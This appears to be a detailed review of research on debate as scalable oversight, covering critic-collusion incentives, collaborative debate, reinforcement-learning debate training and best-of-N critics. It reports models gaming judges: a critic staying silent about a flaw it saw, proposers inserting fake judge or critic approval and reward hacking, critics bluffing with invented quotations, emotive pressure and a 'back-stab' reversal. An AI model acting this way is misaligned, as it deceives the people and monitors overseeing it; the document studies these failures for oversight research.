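The critic had already endorsed the program when it noticed this flaw while reasoning. It recalled the instruction not to change its position and wrote a speech calling the program fundamentally correct. The proposer's next speech addressed the flaw, which suggests that the critic's reasoning had leaked into the debate. The judge rejected the program for the same flaw. Elasky and colleagues present the case as a success in which the critic argued from the correct minimum, but the critic's stance and both its speeches endorse the program.

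The critic's stated reason for staying silent was the ban on changing sides, and not the prospect of a shared win. The researchers did not train the models on any reward, so the experiment cannot show whether a shared win would teach critics to collude. The incentive is easy to calculate, though. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer that both models endorse, and w the chance that an objection to it succeeds. A win is worth 1 point and a loss costs 1. The critic's average reward is then

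agree: a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

object: w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

so objecting pays only if w is greater than a. If the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers that both models endorse, a critic that sees the error should point it out only if it has more than a 90% chance of convincing the judge. The better the pair is at fooling the judge, the stronger the reason to stay quiet.

In the comments on their post, Elasky and colleagues described a different rule for future training. When the models disagree, one wins and the other loses, as in zero-sum debate. When they agree, neither earns anything if the answer is accepted, and both are penalised if it is wrong. If the judge decides what is wrong and the penalty is 1 point, agreeing earns −(1 − a) on average. Objecting then pays when

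2w − 1 > −(1 − a), or w > a/2

When a is 0.9, the critic needs only a 45% chance of success. Most of the improvement comes from removing the reward for agreement, since the threshold would be 50% even with no penalty.

The rule also discourages false objections, as long as the judge usually sees through them. Suppose the judge upholds 70% of valid objections and 30% of false ones, and accepts 90% of all answers that both models endorse, whether right or wrong. The three rules then give the critic these average rewards:

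| Reward rule | Agree | Valid objection | False objection | Most profitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared win | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Always agree |
| Mixed rule | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Object only to wrong answers |
| Zero-sum | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Always object |

A critic that can recognise every error would have a J of 0 under the first and last rules and a J of 1 under the mixed rule. The mixed rule also makes collusion unprofitable. A critic that stays silent about a wrong answer loses 0.5 points but saves the proposer only 0.3, so the proposer cannot cover the critic's loss and still gain.

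The critic's best policy depends on the judge. If the judge upholds 80% of objections whether or not they are valid, the critic's best policy under the mixed rule is to object to everything. A judge that copies its critic may do well while the critic is untrained and mostly honest, but in training it would teach the critic to raise invalid objections. If the judge instead upholds only 40% of valid objections, the critic does better by agreeing with everything.

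The rule also gives the proposer an odd incentive. A correct answer earns it 0.4 points on average if the critic falsely objects, but at most zero if the critic endorses the answer. The proposer might therefore learn to write correct answers that look wrong. The researchers had not tried the mixed rule in training when they described it, so nobody knew whether this would happen or whether the critic would learn the policy in the table.

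### Is this still debate?

Julian Michael, a co-author of the self-play experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grader model with a set of prompts and steps built around it. In his view, research on scalable oversight should test adversarial debate, where the players actually compete. Otherwise, it only tests different ways of prompting a grader.

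Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol is not adversarial. They chose it partly to allow a fair comparison with open consultancy. They said they wanted to train models under both zero-sum and mixed rewards, although this might be expensive.

Michael's description fits the results. If the critic's first opinion accounts for nearly all of the benefit, the judge is in effect getting a second opinion from a better grader. That can be useful and uses fewer resources than a debate. But it doesn't show how the critic would behave once training rewarded it for winning, which is when collusion and constant objection become most likely.

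### The case for collaboration

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, first posted in October 2025, proposes replacing competition between debaters with a protocol called ColMAD. Under ColMAD, each debater is supposed to fill in what the other has missed, accept the other's valid points, quote its evidence, and admit a possible weakness in its own case.

The theoretical argument treats competitive debate as cheap talk, a game in which players can send any message without penalty and a listener decides what to believe. Such games have a "babbling" equilibrium, where the messages are unrelated to the truth and a sensible listener ignores them. Competition alone therefore cannot guarantee that a debate will help the judge. Debaters who aim to be informative can do no worse than babbling, and they do better whenever their messages contain new information.

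This comparison favours collaboration. It assumes a judge who weighs all evidence perfectly and debaters who already want to inform that judge, and it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. The paper accepts that competitive debate can have informative equilibria too, and says that earlier positive results probably reached them. An argument is also not cheap talk if the judge can check it, for example when a debater supplies an input that makes a program fail.

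In the experiments, the debaters were only instructed to collaborate. They still defended assigned sides, and no training rewarded them for being informative. If their initial answers matched, the protocol accepted that answer without a debate, so any shared error went unexamined.

The main test was to detect errors in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task, with 140 responses of each kind. The researchers tested six pairs of models, and one model in each pair was also the judge. The score was F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. Collaborative debate had a higher average F2 than competitive debate in all six pairs. In the four pairs that the researchers tested ten times, it led by 12 to 37 points. When the two models were about equally good, collaborative debate also beat the better model working alone by 2 to 3 points.

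But F2 is a poor measure of whether a verdict carries information. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a judge that flagged every response would have an average F2 of about 89. Collaborative debate scored between 79 and 86. The published F1 and F2 scores are enough to work out how many responses each method flagged. For the task of writing mathematics problems, with 87 faulty responses and 53 sound ones, the counts are:

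| Method | F2 | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 89.1 | 87 | 53 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, collaborative | 90.1 | 87 | 48 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, competitive | 64.8 | 56 | 28 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, collaborative | 90.5 | 84 | 32 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, competitive | 39.3 | 30 | 4 | 0.27 |
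| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 84.7 | 74 | 15 | 0.57 |

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, collaborative debate's 25-point lead comes almost entirely from flagging more responses, both right and wrong. It is no better than competitive debate at telling right responses from wrong ones. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, collaborative debate has a somewhat higher J than competitive debate, but R1 alone has a much higher J than either. These are single runs on one task, so the small differences in J mean little.

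Other evidence in the paper does favour collaboration. A separate rater examined the claims from debates where the models initially disagreed. Collaborative debaters had the largest share of claims that the evidence supported, and competitive debaters had the largest share that it contradicted. Telling a critic to cooperate may therefore improve its reasons even where it does not improve the final verdict.

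They helped less when the debaters were the same model. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini had an average F2 of about 81 in collaborative debate and 61 in competitive debate, while one copy working alone scored 82.

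## A critic trained by reinforcement learning to win

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested rarely objected to right answers, but they had not been trained with a reward for winning. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in which a critic started with similar instructions but received a reward for every vote against the proposer. Late in training, it rarely agreed with anything. The proposer still reached higher accuracy than it did without a critic.

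### Results with and without a critic

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed, weaker judge. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, so the researchers could check every answer against the correct one. In the standard debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic commented on it once. One model played both roles, and the judge's eight votes divided a single point between the proposer and the critic.

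For each update, the training procedure picked one turn of the debate at random, sampled several versions of that turn and continued the debate from each one to the end. It therefore compared a critique with other critiques of the same solution, and a solution with other solutions to the same problem. The update then made the versions that earned more votes more likely.

The researchers compared debate with two training methods that had no critic. In the first, the judge voted on the solution alone. In the second, the model earned its reward by matching the true answer, which shows roughly how much it could learn from perfect feedback. The table gives the highest accuracy on validation problems, which the model did not train on.

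| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. That percentage is uncertain because the upper end of the gap comes from a single run. If that run, which used true answers, had peaked one point higher or lower, debate's share would have been 37% or 57%, respectively. The four debate runs were also not exact repeats, since three used different limits on the length of the critique and one gave the critic different instructions.

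Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics are overconfident, because they counted several attempts at the same problem as if they were independent. Suppose a sample has eight attempts at each of 125 problems, or 1,000 in total. An accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 1.4 points if the attempts were independent, and 3.9 points if all eight attempts at each problem succeeded or failed together. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, and the difference to explain is only about two points.

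Comparing only the peaks also omits what happened later in training. Without a critic, accuracy soon peaked and then fell as reward hacking set in, whereas with a critic it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The researchers could find each peak only because they had the true answers. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop, and would lose more than two points by training too long without a critic.

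The judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, shows the same contrast. It fell quickly without a critic and held up with one. To see why a falling MCC matters, suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and that the judge accepts 65 of these and 9 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.66. The proposer then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The answers are no better, but the proposer's average reward has risen from 0.74 to 0.96 and the judge's MCC has dropped to 0.20.

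### How the proposer fooled the judge on its own

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert remarks into its solutions in the voice of the judge or the critic, as if they had already approved the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial.

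One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, the secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The correct count is 704, which includes cases where the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch and cases where it arrives after some of the older letters are done. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, and answered 128. The real judge accepted the solution, which also included a claim that "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic took part, and an imaginary judge's praise for its logic.

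*More Convincing, Not More Correct* similarly found that training raised reward but not accuracy in a much smaller model. After the model was trained by self-play against a judge on school mathematics problems, the judge accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

A trick that fools the judge is useful on almost any problem, unlike a mathematical technique. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained models on a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from true answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on its training problems. The model that learned from the judge's votes lost less of its reward on new problems, which suggests that much of what it had learned was how to persuade. The same reasoning applies to a critic, because a bluff that works against one solution will often work against the next.

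### From conceding to objecting

In most runs, the critic's instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose duty to the truth came before winning. If the solution was wrong, the critic was supposed to explain the one error that changed the answer, and if the solution was right, to say so. The instructions described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the role.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It had learned two main approaches. One was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, which often convinced the judge. The other was to quibble with the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but seldom a majority.

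In another run, the critic was told to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it could find no error, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was right. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic objected and quibbled just as it had under the other instructions.

The reward overrode the instruction because it did not depend on the critic's honesty. Suppose the procedure samples four critiques of a correct solution. Two concede, and the judge gives all eight votes to the proposer, so they earn zero. A weak objection also earns zero. A quibble about wording wins one of the eight votes and earns 0.125. Training then makes the quibble more likely and the other three critiques less likely. On a wrong solution, a concession might earn 0.25 because the judge sometimes votes against the solution anyway, while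 pointing out the error earns 0.875. In both cases the critique with the highest reward is an objection, so over thousands of such comparisons the critic gradually stops conceding. The instruction affects only which critiques the critic tries at first.

Irving and colleagues had suggested graded scores partly to discourage desperate accusations. Here, a graded score probably encouraged quibbling, because most quibbles would have earned nothing if only the majority verdict had counted. Graded scores deter bad objections only when the critic has something to lose, and a critic that scores zero for conceding risks nothing by objecting.

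The judge therefore learns almost nothing from the critic's stance late in training. If 75% of the answers are right and the critic concedes to 5% of all answers, its J is at most 0.07, even if every concession is correct. The model could have done better, since it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it with true labels instead.

In self-play, a stable win rate can mean that both players have stopped learning or that they are improving at the same pace. To check whether each player was still improving, the researchers played each version of one role against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of the other. Later versions of the critic won more often until about a quarter of the way through training, and later versions of the proposer did so until about 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign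 that they were cycling through the same strategies.

### Why the proposer improved anyway

An always-objecting critic doesn't harm the proposer's training if its objections take more votes away from wrong answers than from right ones. The proposer learns from the difference in reward between its own attempts at a problem. In the example with 100 answers, a right answer earned 0.63 more on average than a wrong one before the proposer learned to persuade, and only 0.09 more afterwards. These differences are the judge's J. The critic's reasons can keep the judge's J high even when the critic's stance has a J of zero.

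Two published critiques show how this can work. In the first, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It worked out a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed the numbers could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution at that limit, so the numbers could not reach it. The judge worked through the claim, confirmed it and ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was close enough that a judge might easily have accepted it.

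In the second, the proposer had correctly found the two values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The proposer had checked that case separately, and the judge redid the algebra and rejected the objection. In both critiques, the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the Honest Broker instructions. It still used the wording of those instructions but no longer followed the requirement to confirm right answers. The judge could not have told the valid objection from the bluff by their tone.

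The judge's instructions may have helped. They warned that the critic looks for flaws even when the solution is correct, which gave the judge reason to discount the fact that it objected. They also told the judge to assess each objection critically.

Kenton and colleagues say they lack a detailed explanation of why debate keeps the judge accurate, or why accuracy levels off below what true answers achieve. One obstacle is that the judge has to rule on the final answer, which can be right even when a critic exposes a real gap in the reasoning. Debate is supposed to require the judge only to check one faulty step, but in these cases the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder. The proposer with a critic also kept taking shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, though it did not develop the late-stage tricks seen without a critic.

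The team wants to train a good proposer and accepts that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defence attorney who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. At deployment, they would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. But the proposer and critic share the same weights, so the deployed model would still have what it learned from writing the critic's speeches. The team uses debate mainly to stop small cheats that earn rewards in training from growing into broader misbehaviour, and rewarding false objections might carry a similar risk. They leave the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to future work.

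### Word limits

All of these results depended on limiting the length of the critique. In the preliminary runs without a limit, long critiques won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy collapsed rather than just levelling off, so the few votes it still won probably depended on something other than being right.

Judges' preference for length can help either side. *SCOPE (2026)*, which trains models on open-ended tasks through self-play, also had to control length because its judge tended to score longer answers higher. In a debate, the critic also has the advantage of speaking second, so it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. The DeepMind team think some advantage for the critic is useful because it forces the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

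Limiting the text that the judge saw to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training progressed similarly under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracies, but with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game without lowering the proposer's accuracy. The researchers did not test limits above 150 words, so the point at which training breaks down is unknown.

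The critic still tried to manipulate the judge despite the limits. It mixed real objections with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw. The judge had already been instructed to ignore persuasive language. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and debate formats, critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

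A length limit can leave the critic too little room to explain an error. In the problem about the smallest value, the critic could say that the equation had only one real solution but had no room to show why, so the judge had to work that out for itself. A less capable judge, or one facing a subtler mistake, would have needed a fuller explanation. Without it, a judge may accept an answer that the critic has correctly called wrong. Letting the critic write more would help with such errors but would also give it more room to bluff.

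### A weaker judge, and the right to reply

The researchers expected that a judge unable to solve the problems itself would rely more on the debate. To test this, they switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They compared the proposer alone, the proposer followed by the critic, and a longer debate in which the proposer could reply to the critic.

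The judge stayed most reliable when the proposer could reply, and least reliable when there was no critic. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With a reply, training against the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as standard debate against the full-strength judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that how fast the judge deteriorates may therefore matter more than how good it is at the start, although a low MCC does slow learning.

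The critic behaved worse against this judge. It mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly always that the proposer had copied something down wrongly. Without a reply from the proposer, the judge was easily swayed.

A reply from the proposer can help a weak judge because it is easier to see that a quotation is false than to check the mathematics. The proposer only has to point to what it wrote. A text search could also detect false quotations, without relying on the proposer, much like the tool that marked genuine quotations in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. But it would not catch a false claim about the mathematics.

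In one debate from these runs, the proposer had solved a pair of equations correctly. The critic named no error but asked the judge to look closely at a derivative calculation. The proposer answered that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in its favour, noting that the critic had not challenged the result. The reply may not have changed the verdict, since the judge might have dismissed such a vague objection anyway.

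The proposer's replies also became more aggressive, with capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic, but the judge seemed to focus more on mathematical details when it saw a reply. Kenton and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence for longer debates, but say the two players' later speeches were not what they had hoped for. In preliminary tests with the full-strength judge, the reply did not help, apparently because a single critique was already enough to keep that judge reliable.

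### Players told to mislead

A critic that colludes with the proposer would agree with wrong answers. The researchers came closest to testing this by instructing the players to mislead the judge. They told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake that made its final answer wrong. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to always defend wrong answers and attack right ones.

At first, the proposer gave wrong answers as instructed, though sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it looked for the smallest whole number whose roots, rounded down, are all different. It tried five cases, found that none worked, and then gave 1,024 as the answer instead of the correct 4,096. The judge briefly claimed to remember that 1,024 was correct, but rejected it after recalculating the eighth root. In other cases, the proposer revealed that it was supposed to be wrong.

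In each format, the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy with training as it did under normal instructions. Without a critic, it took about a fifth of the training to unlearn the instruction. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than hiding a mistake. Without a critic, the proposer then exploited the judge as before, though more slowly. A critic with normal instructions protected against this about as well as in the standard debates.

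Training only partly changed the misleading critic. Early on, it often overlooked blatant errors or agreed with faulty mathematics. Against the weakened judge, it ended up inventing arithmetic mistakes and bluffing often, and training did not correct this. One reason for the difference is that a critic loses votes by defending a wrong answer but gains them by successfully attacking a right one. The reward therefore discouraged the part of the instruction that amounted to collusion but reinforced the part that called for false objections. The judge was less reliable than in debates with normal instructions, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

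Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild stress test, because a model can learn to ignore them. A habit from earlier training may be harder to remove. The effects of some prompts also persist. When Brown, Kirch and colleagues told debaters to answer wrongly only on health questions, debate training corrected those answers much more slowly than others.

The DeepMind team also distinguish between training a model through debate and using debate to supervise a model that may already be misaligned. In the second case, two misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. Training starts with models that don't yet collude, and the critic loses votes each time it becomes slightly more lenient, so the critic should not drift into agreement. As before, this holds only if the critic can find the error and the judge responds to it.

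### Draws, frozen critics and other changes that failed

In separate preliminary experiments, the team allowed draws and used critics that did not learn during training, either of which might have made the critic fairer. Both changes did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. The team concludes that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

This fits the worry that a proposer will learn which errors a fixed critic misses. A critic that keeps learning can in principle respond to the proposer's new tricks, whereas the proposer can exploit a frozen one as if it were part of the judge. This also limits what one can infer from the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, because an untrained critic that helps a judge reach better verdicts today may be less useful once a proposer has trained against it. But these preliminary tests don't establish that every frozen critic would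 fail, and one much stronger than the proposer might last longer.

The failure of draws is harder to interpret. A draw could give the critic an alternative to objecting when it finds no error, but whether it makes the critic more honest depends on the reward for a draw and how the judge decides to declare one. The result therefore does not rule out the mixed rule that Elasky and colleagues proposed.

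The researchers also tried two ways to help the judge without a critic, but neither replaced a critic that searched for mistakes. In one test, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one. The proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to break its solution into short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

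Training a critic alongside the proposer has drawbacks. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak performance, and when the two roles share one set of weights, learning one may interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory needed for the models.

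## A critic forbidden to concede: best-of-N and small-scale training

Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm right answers, but it learned during training to object anyway. In its 2026 experiments, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, instead told the critic that its only job was to argue that the answer is wrong. The prompt included the sentence "You are forbidden from conceding." The critic had to pick one to three flaws and explain them. If the answer was a program, the critic was also supposed to give an input that makes the program fail, if it could find one.

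This critic objects to every answer, so its stance has a J of zero by design and any benefit must come from its reasons. The researchers wanted to know whether those reasons lead a proposer towards right answers, and whether a more damaging critic does this better.

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N instead of training either model. This method samples many outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores best for the player who wrote it. Like training, it makes high-scoring outputs more common. Khan and colleagues had used a simpler version, with a placeholder for the opponent's turn, to study how persuasive debaters affect a judge. Arcadia Alignment tested every answer against real critiques and measured how often the selected answer was right.

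### Selecting answers that survive criticism

The procedure nests one selection inside another:

1. The proposer writes 50 answers to a question.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each answer.
3. The judge reads an answer with one critique and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is right. The probability it gives to "yes" is the score.
4. For each answer, the researchers calculate the average score if the critic drew m of its critiques at random and used the one with the lowest score.
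5. They then calculate how likely the proposer would be to end up with each answer if it drew n answers at random and kept the one that does best in step 4.
6. The proposer's accuracy is the probability that the answer it keeps is right.

A draw can pick the same item twice. If a pool of N items is ranked from lowest to highest score, the item at rank k is the best of n draws with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

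The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above the item, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The researchers can therefore make either player more or less selective without generating new text.

Suppose the proposer writes only two answers, one wrong and one right, and the critic writes two critiques of each. The judge's scores might be:

| What the judge reads | Wrong answer | Right answer |
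|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The answer and the first critique | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The answer and the second critique | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average over both critiques | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Average with a best-of-2 critic | 0.225 | 0.55 |

A proposer that picks an answer at random is right half the time. If it draws two answers and keeps the one the judge prefers without a critic, its accuracy falls to 25%. The proposer is over-fitting to the judge, since its score rises as its accuracy falls.

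When the critic picks one of the two critiques at random, the right answer leads 0.60 to 0.35, and the proposer's accuracy rises to 75%. A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique three times in four, which lowers the scores to 0.55 and 0.225. Accuracy stays at 75% because a stronger critic helps the proposer only if it changes the ranking of the answers, and here the right answer still leads.

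### Results on code, proofs and puzzles

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, with its reasoning switched off to save money, and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. The researchers also tested two other debaters and two other judges. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F, which the proposer had to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

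They also tested a reply from the proposer, which was forbidden to concede as well. With 20 replies to each critique, each question took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500. The table compares the results as the proposer became more selective.

| Task | Judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a reply | Debate better than extra thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Accuracy fell | Less over-fitting, higher accuracy | Higher accuracy | Yes |
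| Lean proofs | Over-fitting | Less over-fitting, higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | No |
| Puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy | Yes |

The last column shows a control for length, in which the proposer got as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, so the critic contributed more than additional text. On Lean proofs, thinking longer helped the proposer more than debate did.

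The reply's effect on proofs resembles overfitting, because the proposer won more often while its accuracy fell. This is possibly because the players argue about whether a step is valid in Lean or whether a theorem exists in its library, and a judge that cannot run Lean or search the library may simply believe the proposer. In a program or puzzle, the judge can check more of the reply against the text it has. Elasky and colleagues found that speeches after the critic's opening hardly changed the verdict, but their critic was free to agree and its first opinion was already informative.

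Overall, the proposer's accuracy was about the same with a critic that chose its critiques at random as with one that used the most damaging of ten. Selecting better replies also brought no clear improvement. Results were similar on 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always, and on programs when the judge could reason step by step.

The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. There were only ten programming problems, and the estimates get noisier as the critic becomes more selective, because they then depend on a few extreme critiques. With replies included, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly on programs, but the researchers could not tell whether the effect was real. They suggest that a benefit might appear on harder questions, or after the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary critic.

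The last possibility may explain an apparent conflict with the preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which fixed critics were no better than no critic. Best-of-N chooses among answers that an unchanged proposer already tends to write, while reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and spread it across questions. A trick that appears once in 1,000 outputs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50, so a fixed critic may look adequate because the sample contains no trick that beats it.

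The choice of questions also favours a critic that always objects. Sonnet got each one wrong in at least half of its eight attempts, so most objections targeted wrong answers. If 95% of answers were right, as they might be in ordinary work, the same critic would have to invent a flaw 19 times out of 20.

### A counterexample and a hunch

Two critiques of one wrong program illustrate what makes such an objection useful. The programming problem describes a network with N arms that meet at a central point, each with M further points along it. A walker starts at the centre and repeatedly moves to a neighbouring point at random. The program must calculate the average number of moves until the walker has visited every point. The problem gives one example, in which N and M are both 2 and the answer is 20. The proposer found a formula that fits the example:

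NM × (NM + N − 1)

After the weaker critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The critic had tried four small cases and concluded each time that the formula gave the correct result, though only by accident. It then argued that such a simple formula could not be right in general, and that the true answer for three arms of length two "almost certainly differs from 48". That is correct, since the answer is 40, but the critic had not worked it out, so the judge had only an unsupported claim to weigh against four successful tests.

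The stronger critique lowered the judge's score to zero. It began with much the same hunch but added a test case with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6 but the right answer, according to the critique, is 4.

Both critiques used this test case, and both miscalculated it. The walker's first move reaches one end and its second returns it to the centre. From there, it has an even chance of going to the unvisited end, and each wrong turn adds two moves. On average there is one wrong turn, so this stage takes an average of three moves and the expected total is 5. The weaker critique got 6, which matched the formula and hid the formula's error. The stronger one got 4, which was also wrong but exposed the error because it differed from the formula's answer.

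A judge who repeated the calculation would have rejected the program for a good reason. But this judge had to answer in a single word, so it had little opportunity to check. If the formula had been right, an equally confident mistake by the critic might still have led the judge to reject the program. A specific test case is useful because it gives the judge something to check, but a judge who skips the check can be misled by a false counterexample.

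The stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because they more often contained a computed counterexample. On another problem, selecting harsher critiques lowered the proposer's accuracy. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a given workload, and it narrowed its search on the assumption that the cost fell steadily to a minimum and then rose. Even in the strongest critique, the critic only said that rounding could break this assumption. The critic offered a "concrete failing case", conceded that the program handled it correctly, and suggested constructing another.

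The program does fail on a small case. Suppose large machines handle 10 units of work for $10 each, small ones handle 3 units for $3 each, and the workload is 30 units. Three large machines or ten small ones would cost $30, but the program returns one large and seven small machines for $31. The critic had identified the right weakness, but without numbers like these, its objection read like one a critic could make against a correct program.

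Switching off the models' reasoning probably made this worse by causing false starts. According to Arcadia Alignment, these made the judge distrust a critic's later valid objection. If the critic could test its objections privately, the judge would see only the one that survived. The judge should also assess each claim separately, so that three failed counterexamples do not count against a fourth that works.

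### Averaging many critiques

A commenter on the post later found that the main results combine two effects, one from averaging the judge's scores and one from choosing the harshest critique. Even when the critic was not selective, the procedure averaged the judge's scores over the pool of critiques for each answer. This averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had little effect except on programs when the proposer could reply. The commenter also estimated that averaging the scores beat simple majority voting by about 20 percentage points.

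Averaging helps because one critique is a noisy test. Suppose the judge's scores average 0.55 for a right answer and 0.45 for a wrong one over many critiques, but individual scores typically differ from these averages by 0.2. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the right answer gets the higher score 64% of the time with one critique each. This rises to 87% with ten critiques each and to over 99% with 50.

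Choosing the harshest critique can undo this benefit. Suppose a critic has no real counterexample to a wrong answer, and its two possible critiques leave the judge's score for that answer at 0.5 and 0.4. Of its two critiques of the right answer, one is easy to dismiss and leaves the score at 0.8, while the other is a convincing bluff and leaves it at 0.2. On average, the right answer leads 0.50 to 0.45. With a best-of-2 critic, it trails 0.35 to 0.425, because the critic chooses the bluff if either sample contains it. Whether selection helps or hurts depends on whether the most damaging critique usually points out a real error or invents a convincing one.

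This suggests a way to discount a critic that always objects. The judge learns nothing from the mere fact of an objection, but it can learn from how far its confidence falls. If the critic's hostile tone lowers every answer's score by 0.2, the effect cancels when the judge compares two answers to the same question. A judge with only one answer could compare its average score with those of known right and wrong answers that the same critic attacked. If known right answers averaged about 0.5 and wrong ones about 0.2, an average of 0.5 would be evidence that the answer is right, even though 0.5 looks like complete uncertainty on its own.

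Averaging does not remove a bias that all the critiques share. If every critique makes the same false argument and the judge believes it, 50 critiques are no better than one. Repeated votes by the judge are also no substitute for new critiques. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, eight votes averaged out the judge's randomness, but all eight were on the same critique.

### Training a small critic to win

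Best-of-N cannot show what a critic learns from one question to the next. Another team tested this in 2026, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as both proposer and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, but in a second set of runs it was the original Qwen model.

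In the short format, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge ruled. In the long format, the proposer could reply to the critic, and the critic then spoke last. The team compared both formats with consultancy and with training on the true answers. Each update used eight debates on each of 64 questions. The team estimated that 100 updates cost about $250, half the price of a single question in the best-of-N experiment, which used a larger commercial model.

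The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than consultancy and worse than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge distinguished right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start and barely needed a critic.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to exploit the judge. After about 50 updates in the long format, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

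The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. It complained, for example, that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the long format, it also learned what the team calls the back-stab strategy, in which it called the solution correct in its first speech and then denounced it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

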